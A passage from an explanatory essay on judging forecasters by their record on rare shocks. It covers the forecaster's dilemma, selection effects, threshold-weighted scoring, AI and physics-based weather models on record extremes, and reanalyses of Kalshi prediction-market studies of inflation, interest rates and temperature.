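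One proposal is for forecasters to try to distinguish real threats from false ones while policymakers decide how many false alarms to accept. In an illustration of this proposal, skilled and ordinary forecasters both catch half of all events, but the skilled ones give false alarms on 16% of non-events and the ordinary ones on 31%. This is a large improvement when events are common, but it is much less useful when they are rare. If only 1% of threats are real, about 3% of the skilled forecasters' alarms will be correct, compared with 1.6% of the ordinary forecasters' alarms.

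Tetlock and colleagues concede that the benefit of their methods probably shrinks towards zero as events become rarer, and that nobody knows how rare events must be before it disappears. They note that it might take centuries to find out who is well calibrated about such events, and even this may be optimistic. If the consensus gives a 0.5% annual chance of a world war and the true figure is 1%, it would take about 1,600 years to have an 80% chance of rejecting the consensus estimate.

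They suggest forecasting more frequent events that may serve as early warnings, such as small naval clashes in the South China Sea. This would provide more outcomes to score, but skill at predicting clashes may not carry over to predicting a major war. In 2022 they wrote that no one had tested whether their selection and training methods could produce teams able to handle extreme risks.

An evaluator can also ask forecasters for a full probability distribution over an event's size, which Tetlock and colleagues accept would be the right approach for extreme risks. But a small number of events limits this method too. The standard error of an estimated tail index α is about α/√n, where n is the number of events above the threshold. With 30 events and an estimate of 1.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.0 to 2.0. The mean event size is twice the threshold if the index is 2.0 and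 infinite if it is 1.0.

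## Judging forecasters only on the shocks

Because any record contains so few shocks, evaluators may want to set the quiet months aside and judge forecasters only on the shocks. People tend to do this in public debate anyway, because they seldom ask who predicted an uneventful year. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) collects examples from the press, including the attention paid to economists who had predicted the 2008 financial crisis and the trial of Italian seismologists who had not warned the public before the L'Aquila earthquake. A court sentenced six scientists and a government official to six years in prison in 2012, and Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists three years later.

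Judging forecasters only on shocks can make one look better than the consensus when they aren't. How this happens depends on the definition of a shock. Some analysts define it as an outcome that is extreme by historical standards, such as a quarter of very low growth, while others define it as an outcome far from the consensus forecast.

### Outcomes that are extreme by historical standards

Suppose evaluators score a forecaster only on the months when a shock happened. If she says 100% every month, she gets a perfect Brier score of zero without knowing anything. A forecaster who honestly and correctly gave each shock a 10% chance gets 0.81. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma, because a forecaster who expects to be scored this way has to choose between stating her beliefs and scoring well.

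The same incentive exists when forecasters give a whole probability distribution for a number. Gneiting and Ranjan proved in 2011 that a proper score stops being proper if the evaluator multiplies it by a weight that depends on the outcome. The forecaster then does best to multiply her true distribution by the same weight and rescale it. If only inflation above 0.6% counts, her best strategy is to forecast as if inflation were certain to exceed 0.6%, even if she thinks the chance is only 5%.

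Lerch and colleagues demonstrate the effect with 10,000 simulated outcomes. Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part with a variance of 1/3 and noise with a variance of 2/3. One forecaster knows the predictable part and forecasts it, which is the best possible forecast. Another always forecasts zero, the long-run average. The third, whom they call the extremist, knows the predictable part but adds 2.5 to it every time.

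| Forecaster | MAE, all outcomes | MAE, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always the average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the extremes, since most very high outcomes are high because of noise. Outcomes in the top 5% average 2.06, but their predictable part averages only 0.69. The best possible forecast is therefore about 1.4 too low in these cases, while the extremist's is about 1.1 too high.

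When Lerch and colleagues made the outcomes more predictable, the extremist lost its advantage, but it was adding 2.5 to every forecast, which is a very large exaggeration. Under squared error, adding any amount up to about 4.1 times the variance of the noise improves a forecaster's record on the top 5% of outcomes. Even if noise makes up only a tenth of the variance, adding 0.2 to every forecast helps. A careful exaggerator can therefore beat an honest forecaster on the extremes whenever outcomes are at all uncertain.

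### The same reversal in growth and inflation forecasts

Lerch and colleagues found a similar pattern in real economic data. They compared four statistical models' forecasts of quarterly US output growth and inflation from 1985 to mid-2011 (106 quarters). They used the log score and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up a forecast's Brier scores for every level the outcome might exceed. Over all quarters, a model that let its parameters and uncertainty change over time did best on both scores. It beat a simple model with fixed uncertainty for both growth and inflation, in the current quarter and four quarters ahead.

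The researchers then kept only the quarters with growth below 0.1% or inflation above 0.98%, about a tenth of the record in each case. For growth four quarters ahead, the flexible model's CRPS was 0.329 over the full record, against 0.359 for the simple model. On the low-growth quarters, the flexible model's CRPS was 0.970, against 0.870 for the simple model. The simple model led on growth in these quarters by both scores and at both horizons. It usually gave wider ranges, which probably helped it when growth was far from normal.

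The paper describes the simple model as the best on extremes for both variables, but its table shows a larger model with several economic variables scoring best in three of the four inflation comparisons. That larger model had done worse than the simple one over the full record. All four models also appeared to predict high inflation better four quarters ahead than in the current quarter, even though the current-quarter forecasts used more recent data. Chance may have contributed, since only about eleven quarters were left, but a comparison that makes older information look better is clearly unreliable.

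### Shocks defined by the consensus's own error

The second way to choose shocks, which Kalshi used, is to pick the months when the consensus missed badly. This favours the challenger even if neither forecaster exaggerates.

Let the consensus's error C and the challenger's error M both follow normal distributions with mean zero and the same standard deviation s, and let r be the correlation between them. The two forecasters are then equally accurate. For normal variables, the challenger's error can be split into

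M = rC + U,

where U is independent of C and has standard deviation s√(1 − r²). In months when the consensus misses by C, the challenger misses by rC on average. If r is 0.5, a consensus error of 0.3 percentage points goes with an average challenger error of 0.15.

Because of regression to the mean, a challenger tends to look better than the consensus when the consensus misses badly. Those misses combine errors that both forecasters share with bad luck specific to the consensus. The challenger shares the errors but not the bad luck, so it looks better by a proportion of roughly 1 − r, where r is the correlation between the two forecasters' errors.

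The actual advantage in MAE is somewhat smaller because U adds to the size of the challenger's misses. The table gives exact results for a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, with a shock defined as a consensus error above 0.2 points in either direction. Shocks occur in 4.6% of months, and the average consensus error in those months is 0.237 points in size.

| Correlation between errors | Challenger's average miss | Challenger's apparent advantage |
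|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.080 | 66% |
| 0.3 | 0.097 | 59% |
| 0.5 | 0.126 | 47% |
| 0.8 | 0.190 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0.214 | 10% |

With a correlation of 0.5, a challenger that is no better than the consensus has a 47% lower MAE in shocks. Its MAE is about 7% higher in the other months. The two are equal over the whole record, but a report covering only the shocks would leave out the challenger's higher error in the other months.

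Even a challenger that is worse than the consensus overall can look better when judged only on the shocks. If its errors were 20% larger overall, with the same correlation of 0.5, its MAE would still be 36% lower than the consensus's in the months when the consensus missed by more than 0.2.

A simple check is to reverse the selection and compare the two forecasters in the months when the challenger missed by more than 0.2. If they are equally good, the consensus will appear 47% more accurate in those months. If the challenger's advantage reverses by about the same amount, it is not evidence that the challenger is better.

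The consensus can come out ahead in the reversed comparison even when the challenger really is better, so the size of the reversal matters. Suppose the challenger's errors have a standard deviation of 0.08 instead of 0.1, and their correlation with the consensus's errors is still 0.5. The challenger's MAE is then 58% lower in the consensus's bad months, and the consensus's MAE is 36% lower in the challenger's bad months. The difference between these figures reflects the challenger's edge, as does the number of bad months. The challenger misses by more than 0.2 in only 1.2% of months, about a quarter as often as the consensus.

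An analyst can also estimate r from the full record and calculate how large an advantage selection alone would produce. This calculation is less reliable in a short record, because the estimate of r is imprecise and there may be only one or two large misses on either side. The percentages in the table will also change if extreme errors are more common than under a normal distribution.

### Economists who called the extremes

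If judging forecasters on extremes rewards exaggeration, people with the most impressive hits should often have poor records overall. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) derived this from a model of forecasting and tested it in two laboratory experiments and in a *Wall Street Journal* survey of economists. The survey asked roughly 50 economists for their predictions every six months, according to RealClearMarkets' *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011). Denrell and Fang used the forecasts from July 2002 to July 2005 and counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average prediction, so they defined shocks relative to the consensus.

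Economists who did better at predicting extreme outcomes tended to do worse over the full record. Denrell gave an example in an interview, *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013). The analyst who correctly predicted the largest number of unusual events, six, had the worst overall accuracy, with forecasts off by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the other experts.

Another economist, Sung Won Sohn, came closest to the actual figures in the last period of the data, when he was one of the few to predict high inflation. He credited his forecast to a visit to a California jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

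NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, a summary from Fang's business school, reports that forecasters who overreact to signals are more likely to make correct extreme calls. Suppose that, for the simulated outcomes described above, one forecaster states the predictable part of each outcome correctly and another overreacts by doubling it. The first forecasts a value in the top 5% only about once for every forty such outcomes that occur. The second catches about two in five, but three-quarters of her extreme forecasts are wrong. Her squared error over all outcomes is 50% higher than the first forecaster's and no better than that of someone who always forecasts the average.

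The survey evidence is weaker than the argument. Seven half-yearly surveys can't contain many independent shocks, and an unexpected rise in inflation affects every economist's score at once. The analyst with six hits is also only one case. The definition makes some of the result inevitable, because an economist who always forecasts close to the average can't correctly predict an outcome 20% away from it. Only people who depart from the consensus can get those hits, though most departures in this survey made forecasts worse.

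If a subject is fairly predictable, someone who understands it will make correct extreme forecasts without many false ones. Denrell therefore goes too far, as a general rule, in concluding that successful bold predictions are no evidence of a forecaster's competence and that even two in a row are more likely a fluke. Two bold successes out of two attempts are much better evidence than two out of twenty, so evaluators also have to find the failed predictions, which newspapers rarely list.

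### Choosing the cases beforehand

An evaluator can avoid both errors by selecting months using only information available before the outcome. Lerch and colleagues point out that it is safe to group cases by what the forecasters said, but not by what happened.

Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, gives the example of a supermarket with perfectly calibrated forecasts of each item's daily sales. If the manager picks out the items that sold nothing, every forecast for them was too high, because expected sales are always above zero. If she picks the day's best sellers, most of the forecasts were too low. Neither result reveals a fault in the forecasts. She should instead select items by their forecasts, for example by taking all those forecast to sell about ten units and checking whether they sold ten on average.

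To compare a forecaster with a consensus, the evaluator could choose months in which surveyed economists disagreed unusually widely or option prices implied a large move. Many of those months will turn out quiet, but they belong in the comparison because a forecaster should lose points for false alarms.

Another good choice is to judge forecasters on the months when the challenger and the consensus were far apart. In the example with normal errors and equal standard deviations, the outcome is equally likely to be closer to either forecast, however large the gap between them, so selecting on the gap favours neither side. It also leaves more data than selecting on large consensus misses. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.5, the forecasts differ by more than 0.1 in about 32% of months, or roughly ten months in a 30-month record. The consensus would miss by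 more than 0.2 in only one or two.

Judging a challenger on the months when it disagreed widely with the consensus is a suitable way to test the claim that it sees shocks coming. To foresee a large consensus error, the challenger must have disagreed with the consensus beforehand, so these months include any large shocks it foresaw and the shocks it predicted that never happened.

### Scoring the extremes over every month

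If forecasters provide full distributions, there is a remedy that keeps the emphasis on extremes. The threshold-weighted CRPS adds up the Brier scores only for levels above a chosen threshold, but it does so in every month, including those in which the outcome stays below the threshold. In symbols, if F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, the score is

∫ w(z)(F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

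where y is the outcome, 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise, and the weight w(z) is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. The weight depends on the level z and never on what happened, so the score remains proper.

In a simplified version with three levels, two forecasters state the probability that monthly inflation will exceed 0.5%, 0.6% and 0.7%. Every month, one says 10%, 4% and 1%, and the other, an alarmist, says 70%, 50% and 20%. In a quiet month, inflation is 0.3%. In the shock month it is 0.65%, which exceeds the first two levels.

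| | First forecaster | Alarmist |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet month | 0.10² + 0.04² + 0.01² = 0.012 | 0.70² + 0.50² + 0.20² = 0.78 |
| Shock month | 0.90² + 0.96² + 0.01² = 1.732 | 0.30² + 0.50² + 0.20² = 0.38 |
| Average over nine quiet months and one shock | 0.18 | 0.74 |

The alarmist scores much better than the first forecaster on the shock alone, but his average score over the ten months is four times as high, and higher scores are worse. He would do better overall only if such shocks occurred in more than about 36% of months.

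Threshold weighting restored the correct ranking in Lerch and colleagues' simulation. With a threshold at the top 5% of outcomes, the best possible forecaster scored 0.018, the forecaster who always gave the long-run distribution scored 0.019, and the extremist scored 0.575. In the economic data, the flexible model again had the best or joint-best score for both growth and inflation.

These scores do not extract more evidence from a short record, though. In the economic comparisons, they generally gave larger p-values than the ordinary CRPS. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a basic theorem of statistics, explains why emphasizing the extremes reduces power. If one of two forecast distributions is correct, no test with the same false positive rate is more powerful than the likelihood ratio test, which uses the ordinary log scores of all cases. In simulations with an average of five outcomes beyond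 the threshold, tests using the unweighted log score had much higher power than those using weighted scores when the threshold was far into the tail.

When no outcome passes the threshold, the ranking can be misleading, because the forecaster who gave extremes the lower probability automatically gets the better threshold-weighted CRPS, just as a hundred questions without an event favoured whoever had said 0%. Lerch and colleagues simulated records of 100 outcomes in which large values were more common than under a normal distribution. As they raised the threshold, the three weighted tests picked the better forecast less often, and two of them increasingly picked the one that understated the extremes. An evaluator should therefore set the threshold low enough that the record will contain a good number of shocks, and count how many it did contain before interpreting the ranking.

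### How the choice of score reorders weather models

For single-number forecasts, Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious way to adapt the usual measures. A threshold-weighted squared error, which Robert Taggart proposed in 2022, now partly fills that gap, and a study of weather forecasts shows how much the choice of measure matters. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared HRES, the physics-based model of the European weather centre ECMWF, with three AI models, Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora. They scored forecasts made one to ten days ahead at 708 starting times in 2022, for every land area outside Antarctica. An event counted as extreme if it broke the local record for heat, cold or wind in that calendar month, based on data from 1979 to 2017.

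When Biegert and colleagues scored only the cases in which a record was broken, HRES was generally the most accurate for all three kinds of record. This agrees with an earlier study by Zhang and others, which concluded that physics-based models were better at record-breaking extremes. When Biegert and colleagues used the same forecasts and weather but applied the threshold-weighted squared error to all cases, HRES did considerably worse than every AI model at the longer lead times, and Aurora was generally the best.

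The reason is clear from how often each model forecast a heat record.

| Model | Heat records missed | Heat-record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast for each one observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES caught more of the records partly because it forecast so many. Looking only at days when records were broken leaves out its false alarms, which made up 86% of its threshold-weighted error for heat. The AI models, by contrast, rarely forecast records because their developers train them to minimise average errors, which encourages forecasts near the middle of the range of possible weather.

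But the threshold-weighted result doesn't settle which model is better either. Suppose the local heat record is 40°C. If a model forecasts 38°C and the temperature reaches 42°C, the miss adds 4 to its score, the square of the 2 degrees by which the temperature passed the record. If the model forecasts 42°C and the temperature reaches only 38°C, the false alarm adds 12. Both forecasts are wrong by four degrees, yet the false alarm counts three times as much. This ratio follows mathematically from rewarding forecasts of the average outcome, and Biegert and colleagues warn against treating it as an economic cost. They also note that the score arguably favours AI models trained on squared error.

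The third method first recalibrates each model, using the observed relation between its forecasts and the weather to turn every forecast into a probability distribution. It then applies the threshold-weighted CRPS. Recalibration removes any general tendency to forecast too many or too few records, so the score measures only how informative the forecasts are. HRES no longer had a consistent lead on this measure. Aurora and GraphCast were better for cold records at medium and long lead times, Aurora was best for heat ten days ahead, and Pangu-Weather was generally the worst. The models differed mostly in calibration, and the forecasts from all but Pangu-Weather contained roughly the same information about extremes.

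The study covers one physics-based model and one year. Its confidence intervals assume that errors are independent across places and times, but a heatwave can break records in many neighbouring areas at once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The reversal between the first two scores is far larger and has a known cause.

### Users who care most about shocks

Judging forecasters only on shocks ignores their false alarms in quiet months, which also harm users because they have to act on a forecast before they know whether a shock is coming. Shocks may well deserve more weight, though, and an insurer or a central bank might say that forecasts hardly matter the rest of the time.

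Suppose a firm can protect itself against a shock for $1 million a month, and an unprotected shock costs it $10 million. Five shocks occur in 100 months. If the firm never protects itself, it loses $50 million. An alarmist who predicts a shock every month is right about all five, but following his advice costs $100 million. A second forecaster gives 12 warnings and catches four of the five shocks. Following her advice costs $12 million for protection and $10 million for the shock she missed, or $22 million in all. A comparison limited to the shock months would still rank the alarmist higher, because he predicted all five shocks and she predicted four.

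The ranking depends on how much an unprotected shock costs. If it costs more than $88 million, the firm does better with the alarmist. At that cost, however, the firm could protect itself every month and wouldn't need a forecaster.

A user who knows how much harm misses and false alarms do can score each forecaster by adding up the harm its advice would have caused over the whole record. Someone for whom missed disasters are much worse than false alarms can then make that weighting explicit, instead of accepting the threshold-weighted squared error, which penalizes false alarms three times as heavily as misses. Different users may reasonably prefer different forecasters under this approach. Anyone who claims that a challenger is better in shocks would have to specify which users it is better for, and how much harm its advice would have caused them in the months when nothing happened.

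## Records of prediction markets and professional forecasters

Kalshi's researchers chose their inflation shocks by the size of the consensus's error, a method that favours a challenger even when it is no more accurate than the consensus. But they also published results for the whole record, and outside economists have since examined many of the same months. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, compares Kalshi's prices with the Bloomberg consensus of economists for inflation and unemployment.

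### What Kalshi reported

The study covers forecasts of annual US inflation from February 2023 to mid-2025. Kalshi Research's *Kalshi's first research report is out* (2025), a translation of the full text, describes the method. The researchers recorded the market's forecast a week before each inflation release, when the consensus comes out, and again on the day before and the morning of the release. They called a month normal if the consensus missed by less than 0.1 percentage points, a moderate shock if it missed by 0.1 to 0.2 points, and a major shock if it missed by more.

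| Months | Market's MAE, one week before | Market's MAE, one day before |
|---|---|---|
| All | 40.1% lower | 42.3% lower |
| Moderate shocks | 50% lower | 56.2% lower |
| Major shocks | 50% lower | 60% lower |

In normal months, they found the two forecasts about equally accurate.

The week-ahead column is the fair comparison because both forecasts were made at about the same time. Kalshi's overall lead hardly grew over the following week, so later news can't explain most of it.

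### Reconstructing the record

Kalshi announced that its forecasts matched or beat the consensus on 85% of releases. This figure counts ties as successes, so someone who copied the consensus every month would score 100%. The study also reports that when the two forecasts differed by at least 0.1 points, the market was closer in 75.0% of months a week before the release and in 81.2% on the morning of the release.

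The researchers call these win rates statistically significant, but the translation doesn't give the number of months they cover. The likely counts can be inferred from the percentages, though Kalshi hasn't confirmed them. With no more than 30 releases, 81.2% can only be 13 wins out of 16, while 75.0% could be 9 of 12, 12 of 16 or 15 of 20. The market did worse than the consensus on about 15% of all releases, which best fits four losses in 26 or 27 releases. The week-ahead record was therefore probably 12 wins, 4 losses and about 10 ties.

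Under a two-sided sign test, 13 wins out of 16 is significant at the 5% level (p = 0.02), but the market had an extra week of news in that comparison. When the comparison was fair, the result was 12 wins out of 16, which is not significant (p = 0.08).

A t-test gives the market a slightly better result, with a t-statistic of 2.1 and a p-value of 0.04, if we assume each win or loss was worth 0.1 points. The market's net gain is then 0.8 points over 26 months, or 0.031 a month. Diercks et al. put the average consensus miss at 0.081 over a similar period, so this would be a lead of about 38%, close to the 40.1% that Kalshi reported.

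The evidence for an overall lead is therefore borderline. A 40% lead over so few months is also weak evidence of the size of the edge. Under the prior in the earlier Bayesian example, a typical challenger is 2% more accurate than the consensus, give or take 5%. With that prior, the reconstructed record implies an edge of about 5% and an 83% chance that the market has any edge.

### What the shocks add

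The figures for shocks are less informative than they seem because of rounding. Diercks and colleagues note that the Bloomberg consensus and the official inflation rate are both given to the nearest tenth of a point, so the consensus can miss by 0, 0.1 or 0.2 points, but not by 0.05. If Kalshi's researchers also used a rounded consensus, their "normal" months, with misses of less than 0.1, are those in which the consensus was exactly right, and every other month counts as a "shock".

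If the consensus is exactly right in normal months, all of its error falls in the shock months, so the market's percentage lead in those months can't be smaller than its lead overall. Suppose the consensus's errors add up to 100 units. A market with 50 units of error in the shock months has a 50% lower MAE in those months. If it also has 10 units of error in normal months, its total is 60 units and its overall MAE is 40% lower, which gives the two headline figures. On this reading, the "shock alpha" that Kalshi announced is the market's overall lead with its errors in normal months left out.

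Shocks under this definition aren't rare either. In the Federal Reserve paper, the consensus has an MAE of 0.081 and a root-mean-square error (RMSE, the square root of the average squared miss) of 0.100. For errors in tenths, these figures imply that the consensus was exactly right in roughly 30% of months, missed by 0.1 in roughly 60%, and missed by more in the remaining 10%. With fewer than forty releases, at most one miss can have been as large as 0.3. If "more than 0.2" excludes misses of exactly 0.2, Kalshi's sample contains at most one major shock. If the researchers also counted those misses, it contains about three or four.

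Selection also explains the size of the lead in major shocks. The calculation in the last section assumed consensus errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, which matches the Federal Reserve paper's figure. The table shows how much lower the market's MAE would be in months when the consensus missed by more than 0.2 points, first for a market that is no better than the consensus and then for one whose errors are 40% smaller overall.

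| Correlation between errors | Market with no edge | Market 40% more accurate throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 59% lower | 75% lower |
| 0.5 | 47% lower | 68% lower |
| 0.8 | 20% lower | 52% lower |

Kalshi reported a 50% lead in shocks. A market with no edge would show about that much if the correlation between its errors and the consensus's were a little under 0.5. A market that was 40% better at all times would show at least 50% unless the correlation were above about 0.83. So even someone who accepts the overall lead has no reason to think the market was especially good in shocks.

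The study's other claim is that disagreement gives advance warning. When the market and the consensus were more than 0.1 points apart a week ahead, a shock followed about 81.2% of the time. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that carried a news report on the study, gives this as about 80% against a baseline of 40%. But whenever the market is closer to the outcome, the consensus must have missed, and any miss counts as a shock. The 12 wins are therefore shocks automatically, and one more among the four losses makes 13 out of 16, or 81.2%. The warning signal is mostly the win rate under another name. (For the day before the release, the translation gives the figure as 82.4% in one place and 84.2% in another. Those could be 14 out of 17 and 16 out of 19, so arithmetic can't show which is the mistake.)

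Kalshi Research offers several reasons why markets might do better during shocks. Traders draw on more varied information and lose money when they are wrong, while economists keep their forecasts close to their colleagues' because being wrong alone can damage a career. These reasons may all be true, but the results can be explained without them. Kalshi Research also cautions that its sample of about 30 months contains few large shocks, which limits the study's statistical power, but still concludes that the results "strongly suggest" the market is superior.

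The researchers didn't report the reverse comparison, on the months of the market's own worst misses.

### The Federal Reserve paper

Diercks and his co-authors built their forecasts from the prices of individual contracts. In one example, a contract that pays if the Federal Reserve's interest rate ends above 4% trades at 40 cents, and the same contract for 4.25% trades at 22 cents. The difference gives an 18% probability that the rate falls between the two levels. They repeated this for every contract to produce a probability distribution, then tested its mean, median and mode (the most likely single value). The table shows the MAE of each on the day of the release, in percentage points.

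| Series | Bloomberg consensus | Kalshi mean | Kalshi median | Kalshi mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline inflation | 0.081 | 0.069 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Core inflation | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.080 | 0.070 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.109 | 0.117 | 0.107 | 0.107 |

For headline inflation, the market's lead is between 15% and 22%, about half of what Kalshi reported. In the Diebold-Mariano test, the leads of the median and the mode are significant at the 10% level but not at the 5% level. For core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, and for unemployment, no difference is significant.

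The result also depends on the measure. By RMSE, the mean beats the consensus on headline inflation at the 5% level (0.080 against 0.100), while the median and the mode don't beat it significantly. The median is the best forecast under absolute error and the mean is the best under squared error, and the market significantly beats the consensus on headline inflation when each is matched with its measure. But three summaries, two measures and three series make 18 comparisons with the consensus. If the market had no edge, about one of them would favour it at the 10% level by chance. Three did, all for headline inflation, and they aren't independent because they use the same prices and months.

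The observed lead on headline inflation was significant only at the 10% level. This implies that, if the true edge were the same size, a test with 80% power would need two to three times as many releases as the paper had.

Diercks and colleagues found a smaller lead than Kalshi did, even though they used prices from the day of the release, which should help the market. The two samples differ slightly, and the methods of turning prices into a forecast may differ too. Diercks and colleagues used the last traded price because the gap between bids and offers was sometimes very wide for unlikely outcomes. A smaller lead is also to be expected if the first announced result was partly luck. But the two studies can't count as separate confirmations of each other, because most of the months that gave Kalshi its lead are in both.

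The paper's introduction reports a "statistically significant improvement" for headline inflation, but a few pages later the economists describe the market's inflation forecasts as "roughly comparable" to the consensus. "Roughly comparable" better describes the three series together.

### Leaving out one observation

Diercks and his colleagues found that Kalshi's median and mode forecasts of the interest rate were exactly right on the eve of every Federal Reserve meeting since 2022. Futures on the federal funds rate, the traditional market forecast, had a mean absolute error of 0.010 percentage points, and the difference is significant at the 5% level. They add that the difference is driven by one observation, the September 2024 meeting. Traders were split beforehand between a quarter-point and a half-point cut, and Kalshi's traders gave more weight to the half-point cut, which was correct.

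A leave-one-out check shows how much a result depends on any single case. The analyst repeats the comparison once for each observation, leaving that observation out, and reports the range of results. In the invented five-month record at the start, the challenger's average lead was 0.050. Without May, the challenger trails by an average of 0.0175, so its whole lead came from that month.

The reconstructed Kalshi inflation record depends less on any single month. Leaving out any one of the 12 wins reduces the lead from 0.031 to 0.028 and raises the p-value from 0.04 to 0.07. Leaving out one of the four losses lowers the p-value to 0.02. No single omission reverses the result, but omitting a win makes it no longer significant at the 5% level.

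For interest rates, the paper's own account implies that Kalshi's perfect record would no longer distinguish it if the September 2024 meeting were left out. That meeting was a close call, so it provides little evidence. If one market gives a half-point rate cut a 60% chance and another gives it 40%, the outcome favors one market over the other by a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 to 1. Scoring each market by whether its most likely outcome occurred counts one as right and the other as wrong, despite this small difference.

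The comparison is also uneven because a futures price is an average of the possible rates, while the mode is always one of them. If traders put 60% on a half-point cut and 40% on a quarter-point cut, the average is a cut of 0.40 points. When the half-point cut happens, that average misses by 0.10 points and the mode is exactly right, although both come from the same probabilities. Kalshi had no advantage when its own mean was compared with the futures, since the MAE was the same and Kalshi's RMSE was higher, 0.030 against 0.020.

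Leave-one-out tests should report what happens to the size of the lead as well as to its significance. One win among ties gives a t-statistic of exactly 1, however large the win (see the section on significance tests), so September 2024 can't have made the result significant by itself. Small errors at other meetings must have contributed. If futures traders give a 2% chance to a surprise move of a quarter of a point and it doesn't happen, the average is off by 0.005 points, while the mode is exactly right. Such small errors nearly always favour the mode. Removing September 2024 could shrink the average lead but raise the t-statistic, because the one large difference adds a lot of noise.

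At longer horizons, the paper compares Kalshi with the New York Fed's survey of professional forecasters instead of with futures. About 150 days before a meeting, the two had very similar mean absolute errors.

### An older market, and luck among economists

Before Kalshi, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank developed a market in economic data called Economic Derivatives, which has since closed. Refet Gürkaynak and Justin Wolfers studied its early results in 2005. They read its option prices as a probability distribution and compared the mean with a survey of professional forecasters, a design that most later studies follow. The two forecasts were broadly similar. Their record was also short, so they couldn't rule out a modest edge, but it showed nothing close to a 40% advantage.

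Antonello D'Agostino, Kieran McQuinn and Karl Whelan asked whether economists in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters differ in accuracy by more than luck would produce. Suppose 40 equally skilled economists forecast inflation for 25 months, with independent errors and an average miss of 0.10 points. The luckiest will have an average miss of about 0.067 points, a third lower than the rest of the panel, and may well gain a reputation for skill.

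Their test randomly reassigns the forecasts submitted in each period among the participants, creating an artificial survey in which nobody is better than anyone else. Shuffling within each period preserves the errors that all economists share, which would otherwise distort the comparison. Repeating the shuffle many times shows how good the best record and how bad the worst record would be by luck.

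One study found little evidence that the best forecasters did better than the luckiest members of an equally skilled group would. A few forecasters did worse than bad luck could explain. Poor forecasters are easier to identify than good ones, probably because there is no limit to how wrong a forecast can be, while even an excellent economist will make errors when unforeseeable events occur. The top places in a newspaper's ranking of economists by last year's accuracy therefore mostly reflect luck.

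### Five years of temperature markets

Daily high temperatures give forecasters a longer record than monthly inflation figures do over the same period. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (Crosier, 2026) uses Kalshi's daily contracts for seven American cities, covering 7,590 city-days between January 2022 and August 2026. It compares the mean of the market's distribution with six public weather forecasts at several times of day. The table shows the results one hour after trading opened, on the morning before the day being forecast.

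| Benchmark | Benchmark's RMSE | Market's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Official forecast, edited by meteorologists | 2.83°F | 13.9% |
| National Blend of Models, the best single forecast | 2.70°F | 9.8% |
| Weighted combination of all six | 2.45°F | 3.1% |
| Simple average of all six | 2.43°F | 2.1% |

The market's lead shrinks by more than two-thirds when it is compared with a combination of forecasts instead of the best single forecast, again because averaging improves accuracy. The smaller figures are the relevant ones, since a combination of weather forecasts is equivalent to a consensus. Crosier weighted the forecasts in his combination using only data from earlier days, and a simple average did slightly better than the weighted one. He also reports that a concurrent study by Patrick Brown, which covered a different exchange and 24 locations, found the market far ahead of individual forecasts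 but only a little ahead of a combination.

The remaining lead is small, but the record is long enough to detect it. At the opening hour, the 3.1% lead over the weighted combination is significant at the 1% level. The 7,590 city-days aren't independent, because one cold front can spoil the forecasts for New York and Philadelphia on the same day. Crosier therefore averaged the score differences across cities and ran his tests on one number per date, which leaves no more than about 1,700 observations. It would take about 140 years of monthly inflation releases to provide that many.

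The market's lead depends partly on which days are included. Crosier used quoted prices to identify and exclude thinly traded markets, about 14% of the observations. This is legitimate because anyone can see the quotes before the outcome, but someone who needs a forecast every day can't skip those days. With all the observations included, the market's lead at the opening hour falls to 8.0% over the best single forecast and 1.9% over the combination. By the last comparison, on the morning of the day being forecast, the lead over the combination is 0.7% and no longer significant.

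Traders can read every public forecast before they bet, so the market's lead shows only that they add something to those forecasts. One of the benchmarks, a public forecast called LAMP, uses live observations and comes out hourly, but the archive keeps only every sixth forecast. The version in the comparison was therefore two hours old at the opening hour and four hours old in the evening. Since LAMP did the most to improve the combination during the day, fresher versions might have reduced the market's lead further.

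Crosier's results are also better evidence than Kalshi's inflation study that markets help most when forecasting is hard. From November to June, when weather fronts make temperatures difficult to predict, the market's error was 10% to 16% lower than that of the best public forecast. From July to October it was only 1% to 4% lower. In Miami, where temperatures change little from day to day, the market had no consistent lead. The city and season are known in advance, so grouping days by them doesn't favour the market the way grouping by the public forecast's errors would. Crosier also calculates that each extra degree of error in the public forecast adds about six percentage points to the market's lead. That figure is less reliable because it does depend on grouping cities and months by those errors.

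### One election scored many times

A record can contain many scores and still be short. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that in the 2024 US presidential race, every market it examined had a better Brier score than every model based on polls. The scores are daily averages, and those for the battleground states cover October 7 to November 5.

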